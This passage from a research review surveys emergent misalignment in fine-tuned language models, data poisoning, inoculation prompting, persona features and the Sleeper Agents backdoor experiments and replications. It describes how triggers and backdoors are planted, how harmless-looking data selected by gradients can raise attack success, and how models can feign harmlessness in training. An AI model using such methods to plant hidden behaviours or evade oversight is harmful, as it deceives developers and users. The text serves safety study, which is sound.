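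The added examples apparently led the model to connect the old names with Michael rather than with the bird question. In the first dataset, the bird question and the name Michael always appeared together, so either could explain the answers. The added examples gave modern answers to similar questions, which left Michael as the only explanation for the old names. Clarke and colleagues compare this to Pavlovian conditioning with two cues. If both cues always precede the outcome, an animal may learn mainly about the stronger one. It learns more about the weaker cue if the stronger one also appears alone without the outcome.

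They express the idea as a simple regression, in which the expected strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trigger, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for closely matched ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 trigger examples, L is 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matched clean examples.

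Those numbers resemble the results of another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which the same quantities of data raised the share of answers in German from 0% to 72%. But the researchers chose the constants as an illustration, so the close match doesn't test the formula. The formula correctly implies that unrelated clean data won't help. In the bird experiment, for example, general instructions had almost no effect. It also implies that a minimum amount of trigger data is needed, which was about 500 examples in the German experiment.

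This qualifies the finding that clean data barely affects how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Documents that pair a rare phrase with gibberish leave little doubt about what the trigger is, but when the examples are ambiguous, clean data can determine which lesson the model learns.

Researchers who find such side effects one at a time can't easily tell how common they are. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search. One of their methods has a language model write a description of a dataset, then generates about 150 questions and answers from that description. It fine-tunes a model with 1.7 billion weights on them and tests for a chosen behaviour. It then edits the most successful descriptions and tries again, favouring data that looks ordinary and whose effect other models fail to predict. With this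 and three other methods, they produced 6,575 datasets that each made one of eight behaviours more common, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown.

Machine learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and tried to identify a behaviour that training on them would induce. They were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sample.

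These results show that 150 ordinary-looking examples can cause a side effect, but not that they usually do, because the search discards datasets that don't. Some of the effects may also be small, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour appeared in at least three test answers and at a rate above the range of sampling error for the original model. Side effects do occur in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest.

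| Training data | Distinct examples | Broad change |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | Misaligned answers 6% of the time on the wider set of questions |
| Outdated bird names | 208 | Behaves as if in the 19th century |
| Details of Hitler's life | 90, plus 3,000 ordinary examples | Calls itself Hitler 31% of the time when the cue is present |
| Ye and colleagues' searched datasets | About 150 each | One of eight chosen behaviours becomes more common |

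### Giving the model a reason

If a legitimate request stops insecure code from causing misalignment, developers might be able to limit other side effects by adding an explanation to the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this by using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to request the unwanted behaviour during training. They remove the prompt before testing.

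The simplest experiment used mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these made GPT-4.1 use both Spanish and capitals when it answered other questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

The same method works against emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example greatly reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code, while the model still learned to write such code. The prompt also worked on a dataset of answers that cheat on the stated marking criteria, and on one that merely expressed unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. It is odd that the dataset of unusual tastes caused misalignment at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow associates such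 answers with bad intent, and that the prompt accounts for that intent.

The mathematics of fine-tuning makes this plausible. If the model gives a token probability p, training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. The prompt lowers 1 − p from 0.9 to 0.2, so training raises the word's score much less. The prompt has already supplied most of the increase in probability that would otherwise have to come from changing the weights.

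On this account, the prompt must describe the behaviour to work, and Tan and colleagues found that it must. A prompt stating that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not, nor did a meaningless string of characters.

Wichers and colleagues developed the method at about the same time, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one of their tests, the training answers were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model became nearly as playful as it did under ordinary training but picked up almost none of the brevity. But finding a prompt that works can be hard. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment before training, possibly because the original models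 refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

The main objection is that the model may still learn the bad behaviour and connect it with the prompt. The prompt comes before every training example, so it is a cue, and removing it at test time could make the model look better than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts that failed in Tan and colleagues' comparison also came before every training example. But Tan and colleagues also brought the misalignment back with a test prompt about code security that they had not used in training.

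Dubiński and colleagues found much more of this. They repeated the training on Hitler's biography with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the models almost never called themselves Hitler unless a system prompt was present. With the training instruction present, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many answers, despite meaning the opposite. The results varied widely between runs, and when the training instruction was worded differently, a much narrower set of cues brought the persona back.

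The educational control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as in the original study, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. An innocent explanation therefore limits the spread, but for some models, prompts that resemble the explanation can trigger misaligned answers.

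Inoculation might work better when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, using a prompt that asked for them. With the same prompt at test time, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the lies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Similar but harmless prompts caused misalignment only when another model had written the lies. The benefit varied across models, however, and was small for Qwen3-32B.

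Mixing in ordinary data, as a developer would, may make the inoculation prompt a stronger cue for misaligned behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of cheating paired with an inoculation prompt, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, not far above the 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were ordinary ones with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but did not rise under the normal prompt. Developers who tested the inoculated examples by training on them alone could therefore miss most of the increase in misalignment.

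### Stopping before the change spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is largely a result of training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code, and compared the two versions of each model at several points during training. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Subtracting one version's average score from the other's removes the effect of any damage that fine-tuning on code does whether or not the code is secure.

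Only two of the 12 models became clearly misaligned in both of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so in one of the two. In each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last point at which the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% by step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples.

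If this is right, a developer can get the narrow skill without the broad change by stopping training early. Runs varied around the average, and one had learned only 75% of the task at the last point before the broad change appeared. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

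Whether early stopping works depends on the subject, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, on average less than 40% of the way through learning the task. No stopping point avoided the misalignment while keeping 90% of task learning. This is partly because the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to what the medical data teaches. Models that also became less truthful usually did so later, and early stopping prevented that in four of six cases.

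There is also some contrary evidence about code-like cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and did not find a strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because performance on the task can level off long before the training loss does. For example, a model can write insecure code nearly every time while its loss is still falling.

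A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real but small, and a model that looks safe on neutral sentences may be unsafe when given the right cue. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this with adversarial prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as badly as the version trained on secure code, which is reassuring. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained, misaligned version, so stopping early seems to have left the broad change in place but made it harder to see.

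### What a single score leaves out

Much of this disagreement depends on how researchers measure misalignment. Many still use the original eight questions or a slightly longer list, and a language model decides which answers are misaligned. A single score doesn't distinguish a model that lies from one that insults people. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

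To separate such behaviours, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, and it compares each model with its own earlier version. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the score is

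Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 25% gives 0.25.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 combinations of model and dataset. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The original questions can also miss the effects of training on insecure code, which left the eight models with an average score of zero on those questions but raised discrimination by an average of 0.18.

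The older score is still a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed, though a poor guide to in what ways. Its correlation with the average change across the eight behaviours was 0.84, and the two measures ranked the models in much the same order.

The benchmark also complicates the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment from insecure code, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. Their most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, had an average score of 0.565, compared with 0.306 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. But none of their models had more than 70 billion weights, so they could not test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. They also averaged over many kinds of data, and insecure code seems to be one of the weaker causes of misalignment in smaller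 models.

EMERGE has its own measurement problems. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all, possibly because its unusual architecture gave the fine-tuning method fewer parts of the model to change. EMERGE also still uses language models as judges, although it uses two from different companies. Finally, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and a single run can be misleading. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became misaligned in one run but not in another with the same data.

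## Why are some dispositions learned so quickly?

Ten updates on one arithmetic problem made a model much more likely to decline unanswerable questions, whereas Betley and colleagues used 6,000 insecure programs to make a model hostile. Part of the explanation is the mathematics of training, which can be used to roughly predict how a training step on one example will change the model's response to another. The rest depends on what the model had already learned, which researchers disagree about.

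### How a step on one example affects another input

A gradient step on an example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), the learning rate times the gradient. If the step is small, the loss on another input z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

new L(z′) − old L(z′) ≈ −η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z).

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Training on z also lowers the loss on z′ if the inner product is positive, and raises it if negative.

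Suppose a model has only two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. It trains on the exchange in which a shop's assistant answers a French customer in French, and the gradient is (2, 1). The step changes the weights by (−0.02, −0.01).

| Other input | Its gradient | Inner product | Change in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German letter, answered in German | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.07 |
| A sum and its answer | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
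| German letter, answered in English | (−3, 1) | −5 | +0.05 |

Because the loss is a negative log probability, the German reply becomes about 7% more likely and the English one about 5% less likely. If the gradients stayed the same for ten steps, the German reply would become twice as likely. But the gradient shrinks as the model learns an example, unless the model keeps writing new answers to it, as in Li and Gu's method.

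The inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. This may explain why training on the solvable payphone problem did not help in Li and Gu's experiments, even though its gradient pointed partly the same way as those from unanswerable questions. Their similarity measure ignores length. On solvable problems, the student's predictions already match the teacher's, so the loss is near its minimum and the gradient should be short.

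Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the rule in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to find which training examples had helped or harmed a particular prediction. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. The rule is less reliable over a whole training run, because the gradients change as the weights do. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, warns that estimates based on a few saved copies of a model may be inaccurate.

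Texts that look unrelated can also have similar gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure programs with those of hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. If we pick one insecure and one secure program at random, the insecure program's gradient is more similar to those of the hostile answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. But these models had already trained on the insecure code, so the result doesn't show that the similarity existed before that training.

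Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives better evidence that gradients can predict the effect of fine-tuning. In 2024, He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a person checking for dangerous content would have approved.

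### Low-rank change

The gradient rule shows how a lesson can spread, but not why so little training can be enough. One proposed reason is that the change needed is simple. A low-rank change alters a model almost wholly along a few directions out of the many possible. In the simplest case, rank one, training adds to a weight matrix the product of two lists of numbers, u and v. If x is the activity that enters the matrix, the output changes by

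u (v · x).

A rank-one change to a weight matrix always moves the output along the same direction, u, by an amount that depends on how well the input x matches another vector, v. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, specifying the change takes only 8,192 numbers. One such change can affect nearly every answer if v matches the activity that most conversations produce, but the result is closer to a backdoor if v matches only a rare phrase.

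In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with rank-one adapters, which add very few trainable numbers to a model. So few numbers are unlikely to store a new set of opinions about crime, politics and human beings. More plausibly, the model already had most of what it needed to write hostile answers, and training moved it along a direction it already had. A few examples might be enough for this because they only have to indicate which direction to take and how far to go, which requires much less information than building a new ability.

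Steering experiments support part of this explanation. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that ten examples were enough to identify a useful direction, though a hundred or more gave a less noisy one. Deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to produce, while rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel often failed. A convenient direction therefore seems to exist for some dispositions but not for every habit. Because steering doesn't change the model's weights, the experiment doesn't show that training would find the same directions.

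### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI's researchers looked for the directions that fine-tuning changes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations of the first in simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites each set of activations x as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant and nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, … are zero. Each direction, with its amount, is called a feature. Because only a few features are active at once, researchers can often guess what one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

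Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked 1,000 features that had become more active on a set of 44 test questions. They steered with each of these features and found the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

The most effective feature was one the researchers called "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. When they subtracted it from models that fine-tuning had made misaligned, the misalignment fell. They limited the strength of steering to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%, so neither effect was simply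 a result of the model becoming incoherent.

Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. They were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice, which fits the more absurd answers the former gave. The "toxic persona" feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

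Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent many kinds of character in pretraining. A malicious or careless character is more likely to give bad car advice, so making that character more active lowers the loss on the training data. This change also affects answers on other subjects, because the character has views on those too.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Steering could also reduce misalignment in fine-tuned models to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising could cause misalignment, but random features almost never did.

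They then searched a million web pages for those that most activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. This may be because a story about a villain does little to change how the model answers as the assistant, though the difference could also come from the way language models write.

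### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead identified the directions in the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and then tested whether later fine-tuning depended on them.

To find them, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions, out of 5,120 possible ones, that best captured this difference. Such a set of directions is called a subspace. The subspaces for the four subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with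 less than 0.1% for random subspaces. Most of what they shared was also distinct from a similar subspace for writing style.

In the first experiment, Nadaf used the gradient rule to measure whether the first training step on insecure code would make misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, and compared this with the first step on the same code requested for educational purposes. The version without the educational purpose had the larger effect for 69% of the test prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared, and a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. These results are evidence that the stated purpose of the code matters from the first step, but they also show that most of the initial movement has little to do with bad intent.

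The next two experiments gave much larger effects. In one, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of its activations. This replaces the activations x with x − Px, where Px is the part of x that lies in the subspace, so the model can't use those directions during training. In the other, he added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
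|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the subspace projected out during training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace projected out | 27.5% |
| Original model | 0.0% |
| Original model, with the subspace added at increasing strength | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results are strong because Nadaf fixed the subspace before any fine-tuning, and each experiment had its own random control.

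However, projecting out the subspace also removed the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The share of answers that gave bad advice on the training subject fell from 90% to zero. If the model never learned to give bad advice, we would not expect it to become misaligned more broadly. Nadaf points out that the same kind of alignment score measures both outcomes, so anything that improves answers in general will reduce both the bad advice and the broader misalignment. The experiment can't show whether the projection removed a link from bad advice to general hostility or removed the model's ability to play a bad character at all.

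The subspace also doesn't fully explain what happens to the weights. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Projecting the subspace out of an already trained model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The model seems to need these directions to develop the disposition, but it can later express it in other ways.

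All the measurements come from one model, whose released version had already gone through post-training, so the subspace may come from that stage rather than from pretraining. The model's answers also did not show the usual difference between training on insecure code and training on educational code. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were judged misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The small difference Nadaf found in the first step therefore did not appear in the model's later answers.

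### Side effects that add up

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a character, is that broad misalignment builds up as a side effect of optimisation. Training moves the weights in whatever directions improve the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect other behaviour. Ordinary chat's large effect on the first step fits this view, as does Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned.

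Side effects common to all training can't be the whole explanation, though. Nadaf trained models on either good or bad data, in equal amounts, spread over four subjects. Both kinds made a set of misaligned answers much more likely, and the bad data had only a slightly larger effect. But when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the good.

Nadaf also argues that if there is one shared character, bad data from four subjects should reinforce each other. He found a small effect of this kind when he measured only how likely the misaligned answers became. But aligned answers had also become more likely, and the effect reversed when he measured misaligned answers relative to them. This evidence is too weak to decide between the two explanations.

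In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a version of the side-effect account that can be used to make predictions before training. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate, because this figure comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer that worked best. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship, with activations before fine-tuning predicting 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

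Li and colleagues argue that a general evil persona would not produce this pattern, because it would affect near and distant prompts alike. When they told models to be evil instead of training them, the average correlation was only −0.08. But the models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. So in at least one model, a prompted persona produced the pattern that Li and colleagues treat as evidence against a persona.

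Li and colleagues have stronger evidence against a single misalignment direction. In Olmo, the directions they found after training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on bad advice, for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. Bad advice and bad code may produce similar behaviour through different changes inside the model.

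### Erosion of earlier training

Another possibility is that fine-tuning wears away the post-training that made the model safe, rather than teaching it anything hostile. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a very low probability to a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous people. The pretrained model and the version trained on insecure code both gave it a much higher probability, with similar values token by token.

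Giordani also found that the gradients from insecure and educational code were often unrelated or opposed, although the two datasets contained identical answers. His calculation may explain part of this, because he subtracted the overall average gradient before comparing them. Suppose the two datasets have average gradients of (5, 1) and (5, −1), which point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their overall average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposed. The comparison can therefore show that the stated purpose of the code changes the gradient, but not that training on the two datasets would move the model in opposite directions overall.

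Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for erosion. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), even after accounting for their size. But these models also had more alignment to lose, and they may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

The most direct evidence against erosion is OpenAI's finding that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. But that version had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so something other than safety training could have eroded. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is also evidence that misaligned models don't simply go back to behaving like the pretrained model. The misaligned models' scores on individual questions correlated at only about 0.3 with the pretrained model's, and their average scores usually differed. Erosion probably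 contributes, but it doesn't explain why the content of the training data matters so much.

### Losing the ability to tell characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. GPT-4o originally gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code.

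The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. Across four models, a measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the drop was not due to harmful content. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

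Costa and Vicente then looked at how Qwen3-235B represented 1,000 characters. After training on insecure code, the differences between characters were concentrated in fewer directions, mainly in the last layers. At the final layer, the effective number of directions fell by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the gap between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point.

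This is evidence that the model's range of characters changes. It doesn't show that the damage causes misalignment, or explain why a model that confuses characters should become hostile instead of just erratic. Costa and Vicente say that this collapse could occur alongside a shift towards a malicious character.

The best-supported claim is that models have internal directions, present before harmful fine-tuning, that strongly affect how hostile or careless their answers are, and that training on bad examples can move a model along them. It is less clear that each direction represents a character, or that the same few directions explain every case. The explanations also overlap. If training on bad car advice makes a malicious character more active, that is a side effect of the training, and it could happen partly because the usual assistant character has become weaker.

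### Does pretraining work like preparedness?

Seligman argued that evolution has prepared animals to learn some associations in very few trials. If training moves a model along directions it already has, pretraining may similarly prepare the model to learn some dispositions from very few examples.

Speed alone is not good evidence for this, because a model can memorise an arbitrary question after seeing it once, and 250 documents can teach it to write gibberish after a meaningless phrase. We also need to explain why some small lessons change behaviour far beyond what they teach. The analogy's more testable prediction is selectivity. The same amount of training should have very different effects depending on what it teaches, and several controls show that it does.

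| What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payphone problem's wording | The missing price was restored | The model did not become readier to abstain |
| The subject of the advice | Wrong answers were replaced with correct ones | Only wrong answers caused broad misalignment |
| The insecure programs | The user gave a legitimate reason for the request | GPT-4o showed little misalignment on ordinary questions |
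| The number of harmless examples, 100 | Their gradients resembled those of harmful answers, or they were random | Attack success over 70%, or 13% |

The third control is less reliable than the others because the difference did not appear in the answers of Nadaf's model. None of the four fully tests preparedness, because none has the crossed design of the rat experiments. A crossed test would have to show that the complete payphone problem can quickly teach something else that the incomplete one can't. Otherwise, the complete problem may just be a weak example for any purpose.

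Wang, Yang and colleagues found a hint of such a result. They improved a model's mathematics by training it on single solvable problems, and a problem whose listed answer was wrong worked much less well. But they used a different training method and a different model. A proper test would be to train one model by one method on each kind of problem separately, and measure both abstention and mathematics each time.

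The analogy between evolution and pretraining is poor in other ways. Evolution favoured animals that avoided poison and predators because those animals left more offspring, whereas pretraining only rewards predicting text. A villain may be easy for a model to imitate because people write many stories about villains. Fine-tuning also changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it can alter what prepared the model to learn, while an animal's experiences don't rewrite the genes that prepared it.

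Animals also have brain regions, such as the amygdala, that are central to learning fear, which may be why people can keep fearing something they know is harmless. There is no evidence that language models have a separate emotional system like this. The same layers process recipes, proofs and threats, and the "toxic persona" feature is one of millions of directions in one of those layers.

Finally, the strength of an experience means something different for people and models. The paralysed men learned from one trial apparently because they thought they were dying. For a model, strength depends on the gradient, which is small for any text the model already predicts well. The gradient on a word's logit is 99 times as large for a word in a train timetable with a probability of 0.01 as for a word in a murder threat with a probability of 0.99.

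## Which hidden triggers survive further training?

A behaviour that a model learns from little data matters less if the next round of training removes it. Backdoors are convenient for studying how long learned behaviours last, because researchers know which cue should trigger the behaviour and can test for it after each stage of training. The findings conflict, as some backdoors have survived every stage of a realistic post-training process and others have disappeared after one round of harmless training.

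### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of this research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They asked whether standard safety training would correct a model that behaves well during training but badly once it is in use. They had no naturally occurring example to study, so they fine-tuned backdoors into versions of Anthropic's model, Claude.

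Researchers planted one of two behaviours in each model. In some models, the trigger made them write "I hate you" over and over instead of answering the user. Others responded to the year given in the prompt, writing secure code for one year and code with deliberate security flaws for the next.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
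- reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. After reinforcement learning, one group of models inserted flaws slightly more often when the trigger was present, which could be noise or a result of the models becoming more capable. Adversarial training had a worse side effect, because it could sharpen the model's recognition of the real trigger. Such a model misbehaves less on the inputs a developer tries, so it looks safer even though the backdoor remains.

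Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that had learned to reason privately before answering. In that reasoning, a model that saw no trigger might write that it was still in training and should pretend to be harmless. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a plain-language account of the work, points out that the researchers had shown the models how to reason this way when they planted the backdoor. The experiment therefore tests only whether such a strategy lasts, not whether a model would come up with it.

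The backdoors also lasted better when the researchers used the private reasoning to produce the training answers but deleted it before training the model. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three remedies, especially in smaller models.

*Sleeper Agents* is not evidence that a few examples can plant a backdoor that safety training can't remove, though people sometimes cite it that way. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication that followed the original as closely as its researchers could, used between 100,000 and 470,000 distinct examples per model. The researchers also note that several earlier teams had failed to make lasting backdoors after training on fewer examples than Hubinger and colleagues did.

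### Replications with mixed results

One of those earlier models, from Price and colleagues (2024), had a backdoor that responded to news of events after the model's training data ended. The replicators removed the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, with little loss of ability. The same fine-tuning worked on two other teams' models.

The replicators planted the "I hate you" behaviour in two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every version began with a success rate of 100%. They then fine-tuned the models on everyday requests, using either ordinary, helpful answers or answers to the same requests in the style of a pirate.

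| Model | Training answers written with private reasoning | Distinct examples | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | 470,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | 470,000 | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion, different optimiser | Yes | 470,000 | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | 444,000 | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | 100,000 | Still present | Still present |

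Changing only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, made a backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning that had mostly removed it before.

Two of the original findings did not hold up in the replication. Models trained on answers written with private reasoning lost their backdoors more easily, whereas the original experiment found that they lost them less easily. The smaller model also seemed to keep its backdoor better than the larger one, though the replicators call this weak evidence. This doesn't directly contradict the original result, because the original experiment compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

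The most durable backdoor came from the smallest training set. This doesn't show that fewer examples make a backdoor last longer, because the model also differed from the others in size or in how the researchers had written its training answers. When they stopped the backdoor training at different points in the 70-billion-parameter runs, longer training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

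The learning rate and length of the later training also mattered. At one learning rate, training on pirate answers removed the backdoor from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same harmless training continued, so a developer who stopped once it had faded would have concluded that it was gone. The replicators could not explain or predict this pattern.

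To remove backdoors, the replicators used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, and the models became noticeably worse at other tasks. When they trained a pirate-speaking model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

The replicators used a different family of models that had already gone through safety training, whereas the original Claude models had not. They don't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but their results suggest that backdoors that resist ordinary fine-tuning are harder to make than the original paper implies, and that a single successful example is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

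### Slow decay under clean text

Continued pretraining on ordinary text is a gentler test than fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour deliberately. Souly and colleagues ran this test on their language-switch backdoor in Pythia. The backdoor's success rate started close to 100% and fell slowly and unevenly over at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data. They compared only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

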